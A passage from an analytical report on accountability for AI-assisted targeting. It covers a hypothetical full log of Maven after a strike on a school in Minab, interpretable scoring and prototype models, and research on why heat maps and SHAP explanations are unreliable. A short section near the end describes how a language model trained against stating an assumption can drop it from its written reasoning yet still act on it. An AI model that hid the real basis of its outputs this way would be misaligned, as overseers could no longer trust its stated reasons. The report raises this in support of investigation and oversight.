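The finding about verification is easier to defend than the finding about anyone's state of mind. An article in Just Security argues that a factually wrong classification cannot make a school a lawful target, however confident people were in it. Lawyers who would excuse an honest mistake could reject that argument, but they would still have to explain why nobody checked recent images of a building that was visibly a school. The duty to verify also varies with rank. Lawfare notes that commanders must work to verify targets well before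 an attack, and cites the view that a measure feasible for a very senior commander may be beyond a junior one. A targeteer could have opened a newer image, but only a senior officer could have ordered fresh checks on every target or asked for more time. Legal analysis of the available evidence was still under way in November, when *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike violated international humanitarian law.

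### What a perfect log of Maven would have shown

Suppose Maven had recorded every input, setting, output and click, and the Pentagon had released all of it.

| Question | What the log would show | What investigators would need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Why did planners treat the site as naval? | The entry Maven received, with its date | MIDB's editing history and the names of earlier reviewers |
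| Could Maven have used the 2019 note? | Which sources were connected | The note, and who had read it |
| How did the site reach the first day's list? | Its rank, the settings, and any text from the language model | The order that gave the IRGC navy priority |
| Did anyone see a warning? | Each warning, and who dismissed it | What staff thought it meant when no warning appeared |
| Did reviewers examine the building? | Which images they opened in Maven, and for how long | Checks in other systems, and conversations |
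| Who approved the strike? | The account that approved it, and the time | Who set the schedule and whether anyone waived vetting |

If such a log contained a warning that an officer had dismissed, the account relayed by Press TV would be much stronger. If it showed that the language model never processed the site, nobody could blame the model for this target. Engineers could also change the site's entry from "naval facility" to "school" and rerun the ranking. If the site dropped off the list, that would show the recommendation depended on the classification. But they could not rerun the human reviews, so they would not learn whether staff with several more hours would have noticed the playground.

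Investigators could not determine fault from the log alone, because the same entries can support different judgements. Suppose the log showed that an officer had the Minab entry open for 40 seconds, with a last-review date of 2016 on the screen and no warning, and then approved it. If the officer had been taught that Maven flags outdated entries, relying on the lack of a warning would be a mistake but perhaps a reasonable one, and investigators should question whoever wrote the training. If the officer had been taught to check the date themselves, approving the entry would be careless, and possibly reckless if they noticed the date and approved it anyway. If a superior had ordered the whole list approved by midnight, the superior would share the fault.

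The log could be more useful for establishing the responsibility of the United States. If the log and the other systems' records showed that nobody had opened an image of the school taken after 2019, they would be strong evidence that American forces had not taken feasible precautions, because newer images were available. This would be true even if investigators never determined whose job it was to check for them.

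## Interpretable algorithmic forensics: Garrett and Rudin's proposal applied to weapons

Even with a complete log of Maven or of Uber's test car, investigators could not follow how a learned model turned its inputs into a ranking or a label. One response is to stop using models that nobody can follow in decisions where a mistake could take away someone's freedom or life. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, both at Duke University, made that argument about American criminal cases in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023) and expanded it in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024).

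Garrett and Rudin write about software that helps to convict people or keep them in jail, including programs that interpret mixtures of several people's DNA, face recognition, and risk scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. They do not write about weapons, though a footnote quotes the US Department of Defense on why future "warfighters" will need explainable AI.

### Secret models and unreadable models

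People call a model a black box either because its formula is too complicated to follow or because its developer hides the formula. Publishing the formula solves only the secrecy, because a formula with millions of terms is still unreadable. A company could also show a defendant how it calculated one score while withholding the rest of the model. Nobody could then test the model on other cases. Garrett and Rudin want models to be readable, and they want outsiders to be able to repeat the tests.

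Some of their examples concern secrecy alone. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of its DNA program. Concerns about the program's accuracy then came to light, and its use ended. A state judge later noted that when a sample actually contained DNA from four or more people, estimates of the chance of a wrong conclusion exceeded 50%. A Pennsylvania appeals court, by contrast, refused to let independent scientists review a similar program, reasoning that the company could not have sold software that was available for free.

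According to *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024), statisticians know what every parameter in this type of DNA software represents. If so, disclosing the software is enough to make it readable. Disclosing a neural network that compares faces would help much less, because nobody can say what its individual parameters mean.

Weapons have both problems. Investigators could understand the Patriot's written criteria once they were disclosed. But if the Russian drones used a neural network to recognise the objects on their list, investigators could not have learned from its full contents why it classified one shape as a propane tank and another as a shed.

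### The claim about accuracy

Officials and judges often accept unreadable models because they assume these are more accurate. Garrett and Rudin call this a myth, and their best evidence comes from risk scores. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use, is said to draw on up to 137 inputs. Researchers including Rudin matched its accuracy with a single rule. It predicts rearrest within two years for anyone who has more than three prior crimes, is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. The rule is simple, though a complicated algorithm found it in the data. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid also matched COMPAS with a simple model.

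One theory is that this works because rearrest depends on many accidents that no model can foresee, so many different models predict it about equally well. At least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read.

Garrett and Rudin also argue that unreadable models do worse in practice because they hide errors in the data. Criminal records are often incomplete. Virginia's sentencing commission found that 45% of the case records it examined did not include the defendant's gender, and 68% of larceny records did not include the value of the stolen goods. With a readable score, a defendant can spot such an error and correct for it. A formula used in New Mexico gives 2 points to anyone aged 22 or under, 3 for another pending charge and 1 for a single recent failure to appear in court, so a 21-year-old to whom all three apply scores 6 out of 13. If a court had already dismissed the other charge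 and a clerk forgot to record it, the defence lawyer can show that the score should be 3.

Experts can also catch mistakes that developers miss. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, Rudin recalls specialists who read a model and objected that it should not include neutral cables. They were right, because the database had a flaw.

Babic and Cohen (2023), who are critical of after-the-fact explanations, support interpretable models where they are appropriate but say they present "real trade-offs" in performance. Part of their disagreement with Garrett and Rudin comes from the type of data. Garrett and Rudin distinguish data in tables, such as ages and counts of convictions, from raw data, such as images and sound. For tables, they say, most modern methods are about equally accurate. For raw data, they accept that neural networks are currently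 the best technique, but argue that engineers can design networks that people can interpret. A weapon that recognises its targets from camera or radar images works with raw data, so their strongest evidence, which concerns tables, does not cover it.

### The right to a glass box

Garrett and Rudin ask for a law requiring interpretable AI in most police work that could produce evidence against someone. They argue that the US Constitution already supports this, because prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defence and defendants may confront the witnesses against them. Defendants cannot properly challenge a calculation that nobody can understand.

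The right would be a strong presumption that the government could overcome. The government might have a national security reason to keep part of a model secret, but independent researchers should still examine the model under security safeguards. If a future black box were much more accurate than interpretable models, the police could use it after meeting a high burden to show why no interpretable model would do.

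This right would not transfer easily to a strike. It belongs to a person accused of a crime. After a wrongful strike, the accused might be the weapon's operator, who would want to prove that the software's settings caused the deaths. The victims' families would gain nothing directly. A government could also cite national security for almost every weapon, so examination by cleared outsiders would become the main safeguard instead of a fallback.

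The burden of proof would transfer better to weapons. An army that wanted to use an unreadable recognition system would first have to build or buy a readable one, test both on the same images and show that the readable one was not good enough. In the truck case, investigators could check the records of those tests to see whether anyone had compared the systems on trucks with long loads.

The software's output also plays a different role in each setting. In a criminal trial it is evidence that the court must decide whether to believe, but after a strike on a civilian it is the event under investigation, and everyone knows it was wrong.

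This difference weakens the best objection to Garrett and Rudin. Durán and colleagues argue that a court can be justified in believing a face or voice comparison that nobody can explain, if there are good reasons to think the method is reliable. They require more than a high test score. Two researchers reported about 95% accuracy in identifying criminals from facial photographs, but no scientific theory connects facial features with crime, so the result deserves no trust. Faces and voices do contain information about identity, and experts can test the software on pairs of images or recordings made under the same conditions as those in the case.

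A commander could use similar reasoning to justify launching a munition. If its recognition software had been right 99% of the time on farmland in the irrigation season, that would be a good reason to trust it there. But an investigator needs to know why the software failed in a particular case, and its overall reliability does not explain that.

### A crane that scored seven points

Suppose an army uses a readable score to decide what a munition attacks. The software gives 4 points for a tracked hull, 3 for a gun barrel and 2 for engine heat, and it attacks anything that scores 6 or more. The munition hits a tracked crane on a building site and kills the driver, who was in the cab with the engine off. The log records a hull, a barrel and no heat, for a total of 7. The software had misclassified the crane's jib, or lifting arm, as a gun barrel.

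Investigators can work out by subtraction what led to the strike. Without the supposed barrel, the crane would have scored 4 and survived. It would also have survived if the threshold had been 8. Investigators therefore have two features and one number to pursue, and can ask for the files showing who gave a barrel 3 points, who set the threshold at 6 and who approved both.

They can also calculate what the munition would do in cases that have not happened yet.

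| Features detected | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hull, barrel and heat | 9 | Attack |
| Hull and barrel | 7 | Attack |
| Hull and heat | 6 | Attack |
| Barrel and heat | 5 | No attack |
| Hull only | 4 | No attack |
| Barrel only | 3 | No attack |
| Heat only | 2 | No attack |

The points reduce to a simple rule, which is to attack any tracked vehicle with a barrel or a warm engine. A bulldozer with its engine running would score 6, and so would a crane, even if the software recognised its jib correctly. If the army fixed only the barrel detector, the munition would still attack cranes with their engines running.

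Anyone could have worked this out by hand before the war, so the official who approved the score could hardly call an attack on a bulldozer unforeseeable. Other thresholds would also cause errors. At 7, the munition would spare the bulldozer but miss a tank whose barrel was hidden behind a wall. At 8, it would need all three features, so it would spare this crane but also a parked tank with a cold engine. Whoever chose 6 either accepted more danger to civilians in exchange for fewer missed tanks or never calculated the effects. Either would be relevant to a court, but only documents or testimony could show which it was.

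### What the score leaves open

Investigators cannot tell from the score why the software mistook the jib for a barrel. The software calculates the score from three findings (hull, barrel and heat), and a neural network probably supplied at least the first two. Investigators can follow the arithmetic applied to those findings, but they cannot interpret the network that produced them.

The philosopher Anders Søgaard, whom *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites, distinguishes inference opacity from training opacity. A model has inference opacity if experts cannot say why it gives a particular output for a particular input, and training opacity if they cannot say how its training data produced its parameters. The barrel detector would probably have both. The points might also have training opacity if an algorithm set them using thousands of images. No officer would then have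 decided that a barrel was worth 3 points, so investigators would have to ask who chose the images, who approved the result and whether the images included construction machinery.

A yes or no for each feature also doesn't show how close the decision was. If the detector needs a confidence of 0.50 to report a barrel, a score of 0.51 for a jib suggests the fault lies with whoever set that limit, while a score of 0.98 suggests it lies in the training images. The log should therefore keep the detector's confidence as well as the points.

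Like any log, the score also leaves open what the operator knew about the building site.

### Matching parts of a picture with stored examples

Engineers can make part of the recognition step readable as well. In a 2019 study, Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others built ProtoPNet, a neural network that recognises bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. When it labels a bird a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, it can highlight the bird's bright red cap and the stored picture of a similar cap. Garrett and Rudin report that ProtoPNet was as accurate as comparable unreadable networks.

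*MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, describes the calculation. A network first converts each region of the image into a list of numbers. It holds similar lists, called prototypes, for the parts it learned in training. For each prototype, it measures how similar every region is and keeps only the similarity of the closest one. It then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each class. The comparison with stored parts is therefore a step in the decision, not an explanation that another program adds later.

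Here is how such a model might judge the crane, if every weight were 1.

| Stored part | Class | Best similarity in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gun barrel | Tank | 8 |
| Turret hatch | Tank | 4 |
| Lifting arm | Crane | 7 |
| Hook | Crane | 2 |

The software labels the crane a tank because the tank scores 12 and the crane 9. If the log kept only the strongest match, investigators would learn that the jib resembled a gun barrel, but not that something else on the crane, perhaps a round window in the cab roof, resembled a hatch. Without the hatch match, the tank would have scored 8 and the software would have chosen the crane. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) makes the same criticism with an example about two penguin species, where the strongest match alone does not justify the decision. A weapon's log should record every match and weight.

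*ProtoSolo* (2025) instead proposes a network that bases each decision on a single prototype. The explanation therefore includes every match used in the decision, but in a weapon, one resemblance could be enough for an attack.

A complete list of matches may still be hard to understand. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) compares several of these models and finds that ProtoPNet mostly learned low-level characteristics of images instead of recognisable parts of objects. People could often guess what a prototype meant from one picture, but further pictures showed that it combined several concepts. PIPNet had the clearest prototypes and the simplest decisions, and was the most accurate on one set of animal photographs. This gives Garrett and Rudin some support, since the most readable of these models did not have to give up accuracy there.

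A similarity score also doesn't show what made two parts similar. *This looks like what?* (2025) examines whether the score reflects colour or shape. For the crane, the answer would change the warning an army should issue. Any machine with a long straight arm was in danger if the match depended on shape, but the danger might be limited to cranes painted dull green if it depended on colour.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, adds that a prototype may not correspond to anything an expert would consider relevant, and that small changes to an image can disrupt the matches. An enemy may make such changes on purpose. Experts can inspect the prototypes and remove bad ones, which is much easier before an attack.

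Newer models, such as *ProtoQuant* (2026), are designed for general images as well as fine distinctions between similar classes. But good results on clear photographs of birds do not show that a model will work with a weapon's sensors. A distant vehicle seen through smoke may appear as a few dozen pixels. Radar is harder still, because a radar image shows how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves, and a vehicle's bright spots can change as it turns. Even an accurate explanation that one bright patch resembles a stored one could mean nothing to a judge.

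Good evidence supports the claim that readable models are as accurate as unreadable ones on tables of data. The claim is plausible for photographs but has not yet been shown for radar. An army could still combine learned detectors with a readable score like the crane's. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers outline a similar hypothetical targeting system in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. It has both learned components and explicit knowledge, and is designed around the law of war from the start.

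### Whether an unreadable weapon can be lawful

Two of the same researchers, Kwik and van Engers, had already asked in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021) whether the law of war permits uninterpretable weapons at all. They accept the trade-off that Garrett and Rudin deny. They argue that armies want autonomy most where people react too slowly or where jamming cuts the radio link. Those places are often chaotic, and because engineers cannot write rules for everything a machine might meet there, they turn to machine learning, which is harder to interpret.

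No treaty directly forbids opaque models in weapons, but Kwik and van Engers argue that opacity makes it harder for states to meet duties they already have. Before adopting a weapon, a state needs to know that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians. Testers cannot try every scene the weapon will meet, and if they cannot read the model, they may not notice that it has learned the wrong thing. A reviewer who could read the crane's score would see the problem with bulldozers and could approve the munition on condition that nobody used it near building sites.

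Kwik and van Engers think that once a state has adopted the weapon, commanders need to know how it will behave in the conditions they face. They do not think commanders need to read the algorithm in the field, where they have neither the time nor the training. Knowledge of the weapon's behavior has to come from earlier tests and reviews. The article cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a failure to find weaknesses in the design phase and tell the crews about them.

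After a violation, a state must stop it from happening again. It therefore has to find the cause and correct or withdraw every weapon that uses the same software. It must also prosecute the most serious violations. Kwik and van Engers warn that opacity can shield users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

Their example comes from finance. In 2017 a US appeals court held that a trader named Coscia had intended to manipulate the market with a trading algorithm, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that would do this. If he had asked only for maximum profit and the program had learned to manipulate the market by itself, proving his intent would have been much harder. Similarly, in the crane case, a message asking engineers to treat every tracked vehicle as hostile would be strong evidence, while an instruction to "maximise tanks destroyed" would be much weaker.

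Kwik and van Engers also point out that a system can be opaque even when people can read each of its parts. The crane's driver may have died because the navigation software chose an approach from which the jib looked like a barrel. Investigators who examined only the score would miss this, so the log must include the route and the reason for it.

They conclude only that one could argue a state cannot use fully opaque weapons and still meet all its obligations. They would also allow developers to add explanations to a model, so they do not demand a glass box in Garrett and Rudin's sense. They admit that a more accurate weapon might save more lives, and leave the right balance for further debate.

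The balance between accuracy and readability depends partly on who would notice a mistake. Suppose an unreadable system wrongly attacks two of every 1,000 vehicles it meets, and a readable one wrongly attacks three. If two of those three are bulldozers, and a reviewer sees this in the score and corrects it before the war, the readable system becomes the safer one, with one wrongful attack per 1,000 vehicles. Engineers could also retrain the unreadable system on bulldozers, but only if a test or an accident had revealed the problem.

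### Wood's case for trained handlers

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks people expect too much of AI explanations. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that they help the engineers who design a weapon or investigate its mistakes, but do little for the soldiers who use it.

Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so there is nothing to explain. A missile that homes in on radar signals follows simple criteria, and its users need only know when it will and will not work. If a weapon contains opaque AI and nobody supervises it after launch, nobody will read an explanation during the flight. If someone supervises it, a short explanation may leave out what matters, and a long one takes more time to read than the supervisor has.

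Wood also fears that explanations could make armies careless. Officers might treat explainability as a formality, or assume that a soldier trained on one system can handle another because both provide explanations. He would rather pair each system, or a small group of them, with a dedicated handler who has trained alongside it, as a soldier does with a combat dog. A good handler knows when a dog will obey and when it might not, without knowing what it is thinking. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, and doubts that a written description would enable a stranger to do the same.

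He cites the USS Vincennes to support his view that teamwork matters more than explanation. The record supports him on this point, since the crew could read the airliner's altitude without understanding Aegis's calculations.

Wood, Kwik and van Engers all think that a commander in the field needs to predict a weapon's behaviour more than to understand its algorithm, and that a readable algorithm helps engineers after a failure. They disagree over whether a state may use a weapon whose algorithm stays opaque. Wood would allow it if extensive training and testing had made the weapon generally predictable and its handler knew how it tends to behave. Kwik and van Engers doubt that tests on an unreadable model can give enough assurance. Wood's view seems stronger for fighter aircraft in open sky, one of his examples, where civilians are rare and mistakes about targets are unlikely. Kwik and van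 Engers have the better argument near a village, where testers cannot foresee every object the weapon might encounter.

Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their weapons to err toward missing targets rather than hitting civilians. This is reasonable in a paper about responsible use, but an inquiry has to establish whether it is true. The crane's score would be good evidence, because a threshold of 6 errs toward hitting civilians.

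Dedicated handlers would help an investigator in one respect, because every weapon would have a named person who was supposed to know it. Wood thinks it reasonable to hold these handlers responsible for mistakes, as with dog handlers. But he also says much of a handler's knowledge is instinct that nobody can put into words. A prosecutor could hardly use that instinct to prove that a handler expected the munition to attack a crane. For evidence of what handlers expected, the army would have to test them regularly and keep their answers.

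An unreadable model could also leave a handler blamed for settings that other people chose. A handler on trial for the crane driver's death could say only that the weapon had never done this before. The score would let the handler's lawyer show that the munition had followed its approved settings, under which it would attack any crane with its engine running.

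## Tests of after-the-fact explanations as evidence

When an army has used a model whose workings people can't interpret, engineers can still run a second program on its output to get an explanation. These programs work on almost any model, and a court can understand their results at a glance. A typical result is a photograph of the truck with its pipes highlighted in red. Researchers have tested the accuracy of such explanations for years, and the explanations have done badly enough that an investigator should treat them only as leads.

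### Heat maps and divided credit

A heat map colours each part of an image according to how much it affected the model's output. The simplest method, occlusion, covers one patch at a time and measures how far the score falls. If the truck's launcher score drops from 0.91 to 0.40 when a grey square hides the pipes, the program colours the pipes red. Gradient methods calculate, without altering the image, how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a popular gradient method, uses the many small maps in a late layer of the network, each of which responds to a different pattern. It weights each map by its average effect on the score and adds them together.

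Other methods divide a score among the input's features. SHAP, perhaps the best known, uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. The program adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one raises the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average rise. The values always add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference case, which someone has to choose.

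The choice of comparison object can determine how an explanation divides credit among features. Suppose a munition fires only at objects that are both hot and vehicle-shaped. It hits a diesel generator behind a clinic and kills the technician refuelling it. An engineer first compares the generator with a water tank, which is neither hot nor vehicle-shaped, and adds the generator's features to the tank one at a time. If the engineer adds heat first, the munition doesn't fire until shape is added, so shape gets all the credit. If the engineer adds shape first, heat gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each feature half.

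The engineer then compares the generator with a parked lorry whose engine is cold. The lorry already has the shape of a vehicle, so the generator's shape adds nothing whether it is considered before or after heat, and the explanation attributes the result entirely to heat.

| Reference | Credit for heat | Credit for shape |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank (neither) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Parked lorry, engine cold | 1 | 0 |
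| Bonfire (hot, not vehicle-shaped) | 0 | 1 |
| Sixty water tanks and forty cold lorries | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Every row correctly describes the same shot. In practice, SHAP compares an input with a set of examples, as in the last row. If one company made the heat sensor and another the shape software, the software company would prefer the comparison with the lorry and the sensor company the comparison with the bonfire, and neither would have to falsify anything. An investigator can avoid this dispute by not dividing the credit. The munition would not have attacked the generator if the generator had been cold, or if it had had a different shape, so both companies have questions to answer.

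### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on the model. They took trained image networks and replaced the learned values with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so the heat maps should change. Heat maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same on every network and dataset. With two further methods, a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird after several layers had been randomized.

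Another test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. On new pictures, these networks did no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it would for a network trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a model, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. A judge who sees the outline of a truck highlighted might conclude that the network had recognised its shape, even though a network of random numbers could produce the same picture.

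A method can fail this check and still be useful on another task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks that had to name only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. An expert witness would therefore have to show that a heat-map method works on scenes like the one in the case, rather than cite a general test result. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted the scrambling test to software that finds objects in a scene, which is closer to what a weapon does.

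Researchers also test a heat map by removing the pixels it marks as important and checking whether the score falls. The outcome depends on how they do it. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, some methods do well when testers remove the most important pixels first and badly when they start with the least important. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that the result can change with the size of the patches removed and with what replaces them. It also cites work showing that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its heat map.

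### What divided credit leaves out

Engineers who distrust one explanation method often run several, but the results can conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom said they had often met explanations of the same prediction that disagreed. They then showed conflicting pairs to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An expert witness would face the same difficulty, because there is no known correct explanation to compare the others with.

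Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on a whole family of methods that includes SHAP, so the trouble is not just a poor choice of method. In these methods, the features' credits add up to the output's difference from the reference. If a model sums a separate effect for each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own effect.

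Suppose two programs score objects by temperature alone. Both give 0.9 at 60°C and 0.1 at the reference temperature of 20°C, so heat gets a credit of 0.8 in both. But around 60°C the score rises with temperature in one program and falls in the other, which learned from launchers whose engines run at about 50°C. An investigator can't tell from the credit whether a hotter engine would have put the truck in more danger. The theorem shows that in models as flexible as neural networks, any credit is compatible with any behaviour near the object in question, so predicting that behaviour from the credit may be no better than guessing.

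Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed the inputs, and checked whether the credits had predicted how the outputs would change. SHAP and a related method came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler gradient methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but none of the methods beat guessing on images. The image test was severe because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas an investigator would ask about the pipes as a whole.

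*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) extends the doubt to rankings of which features a model relies on most. It proves that when two features carry nearly the same information, a ranking cannot do all three of the following: be true to the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. The proof was verified in the computer language Lean. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings, and for some pairs of features retraining reversed the order half the time.

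In a weapon, engine heat and exhaust heat would be a pair of correlated features. If the manufacturer has retrained its software since the strike, a ranking from the new version might put exhaust first even though the old version relied on the engine. Averaging the rankings of at least 25 retrained versions gives a stable result, but it ranks the two features as tied. The result also describes the average of those versions, at most one of which was used in the strike.

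*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative only if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. Several popular kinds of explanation fail this test for complex models, including SHAP values for large decision trees. They can pass if the developer adds a guarantee, for example that the explanation also holds for every input close to the one in question. The proofs concern tables of data, but the idea suits weapons well. A manufacturer could be required to state that its explanation holds for every flatbed truck seen from within ten degrees of the munition's approach, and investigators could then look for a counterexample.

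### When the weapon's owner supplies the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish settings where people share a goal from settings where their interests conflict. Engineers looking for a fault all want the most useful explanation. A bank that refused a loan and an applicant who suspects discrimination want different things from an explanation, and the bank usually produces it. Similarly, an army that explains a strike to the victims' families produces the explanation itself and wants something different from it than they do.

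Such an owner can choose the method, the settings and the reference data, and can defend any of these choices. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different answers to what would have changed the decision for each applicant in a standard set of German credit records. After the truck strike, an army with that many true answers could publish one about glare on the windscreen and leave out the one about the pipes.

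The explanations can also look reasonable when the model has learned nothing useful. In a test on breast tumour records, the SHAP values of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that outside examiners should ignore the owner's explanation, because checking it requires running the model on inputs of their choice, and examiners who can do that may as well test the model directly. This is good advice, but the examiners might only be able to send inputs to the army and receive answers. They could not then know that the answers came from the software used in the flight, unless someone had recorded that software's digest beforehand and could watch the army load the software.

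*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues on moral grounds against relying on after-the-fact explanations. It calls them "insincere-by-design" because a second algorithm composes them and need not use the reasons behind the decision. Blaming people usually requires knowing why they acted, and an invented reason can't support blame. The argument is a serious problem for Gabriel Hallevy's proposal to hold the system itself criminally liable, since a court would have no access to anything like its motives. It matters less in a trial of the operator, whose reasons can be found in orders, messages and testimony.

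### Overhead and radar images

Most of these tests used ordinary photographs, but weapons often use overhead or radar images. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) examined five explanation methods and ten measures of their quality on overhead images. In one example, covering part of the farmland in a scene with a black rectangle raised a network's confidence that the scene contained farmland from 90% to 99%, because networks are unreliable on images unlike those they trained on. An occlusion map would have marked that patch as evidence against farmland.

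Grad-CAM averages effects over the whole image, so it struggles to separate several objects of the same kind. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which it picked out only one. If a munition attacked a convoy, a Grad-CAM map could mislead investigators about which truck had triggered the attack. Few researchers in the field would notice such faults, because only 16 of roughly 200 publications in an earlier review had measured the quality of their explanations.

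With radar images, it can be hard to tell whether a heat map highlights the wrong area because the explanation method is faulty or because the network is. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compared heat-map methods on radar images of targets. Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the background. The paper treats this as a defect of the method and proposes a new one whose highlights stay on the target.

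But Grad-CAM may have been right, because a radar network can depend on the background. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle that researchers have relied on for more than 25 years. Shaya blanked out the centre of each image and trained networks on the remaining frame of ground, 16 pixels wide. The networks identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, networks scored 63.3% without the vehicle, against 2.5% for guessing.

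These networks were trained only on the blanked images, so the experiment proves that the ground held enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that an ordinary network uses that information. Shaya cites an earlier study that gives better evidence of such use. In that study, removing the background cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%.

Networks trained on whole images were right 96.8% of the time in familiar scenes and 22.8% in new ones. Networks given only the vehicle were right 30.8% of the time in the new scenes, so the background had caused some of the other networks' errors. A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied even more on the background, although its ordinary test scores were about the same.

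A heat map that highlights the target could hide the real cause of a strike. If a munition had learned to recognise launchers from images taken on one army range, it might strike a truck crossing similar ground, whatever the truck carried, and investigators would want to know who chose the range.

### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also examine the values inside the network, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. Günther and colleagues treat it as a separate field, so their proofs do not apply to it.

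In the truck case, engineers might search the recognition software for a unit that responds strongly to the pipes. They would run thousands of other images through the network and find that the unit also responds to railings, ladders and launch tubes. They could then set the unit's output to zero and process the truck image again. If the launcher score fell from 0.91 to 0.45, they would have good evidence that the unit contributed to the attack, because they had changed the network and measured the effect.

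The description of the unit would be less certain. "Long parallel lines" is the engineers' summary of the images they checked, and the unit may also respond to something they never showed it. Other units may carry the same information, so a score that stayed at 0.91 would not rule out the pipes as a cause. Engineers should also repeat the analysis on a scrambled copy of the network, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heat maps, to see whether it produces an equally convincing explanation. The work requires access to the network's full contents, which an army will be less willing to grant than permission to send it test images.

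### Reasons that a language model writes

Decision-support systems now include large language models, as Maven did, and these models can produce fluent explanations of their outputs. Suppose an officer asks why a site is third on a list of proposed targets, and the model's answer is that recent images show patrol boats at its jetty. The model generates this answer as it generates any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the file and the words so far, without looking up a record of the calculation that ranked the site third. The patrol boats may have caused the ranking, or the model may have mentioned them only because such files usually give reasons of that sort.

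Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence than a justification requested afterward, because the answer depends partly on the words that come before it. But factors missing from the reasoning can also influence the answer.

A supplier's training methods could make such omissions more common. Suppose testers keep finding the sentence "the image is seven years old, but assume nothing has changed" in a model's reasoning, and they penalise the model until the sentence disappears. The model may still assume that nothing has changed. After a strike, investigators would then find reasoning in the log that looks sound but omits the assumption. They should therefore ask the supplier for its training history as well as the log.

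### Where explanations help

The methods can still be useful despite these problems. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out and answers the critics' case, including Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation completely faithful to a model would simply be the model. She is right, but an investigator can find a gross error with a much less faithful explanation.

For example, Shaya describes an earlier study that applied Grad-CAM to a radar recognition network with 97.6% accuracy on the ten military vehicles. The heat maps indicated that the network relied on the background for six of them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values to measure how much the surrounding ground contributed to recognition, and also found networks relying on it. Shaya's results with blanked images,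 which don't depend on any explanation method, support both findings.

*Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a model that researchers built to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could admit them. An analysis of the model's features showed that it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. These patients had died less often in the training data, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The researchers had built the model to be editable, which let them remove the rule before anyone used it.

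Explanations are also more reliable when many are examined together. One heat map that highlights the corner of an image may be a fluke, but 500 that highlight the same corner probably are not. Earlier researchers had grouped heat maps to find shortcuts that a model used repeatedly, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds statistical tests over whole datasets. An army could run this kind of check before it buys a weapon, when everyone involved shares an interest in finding faults.

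### Replaying the software

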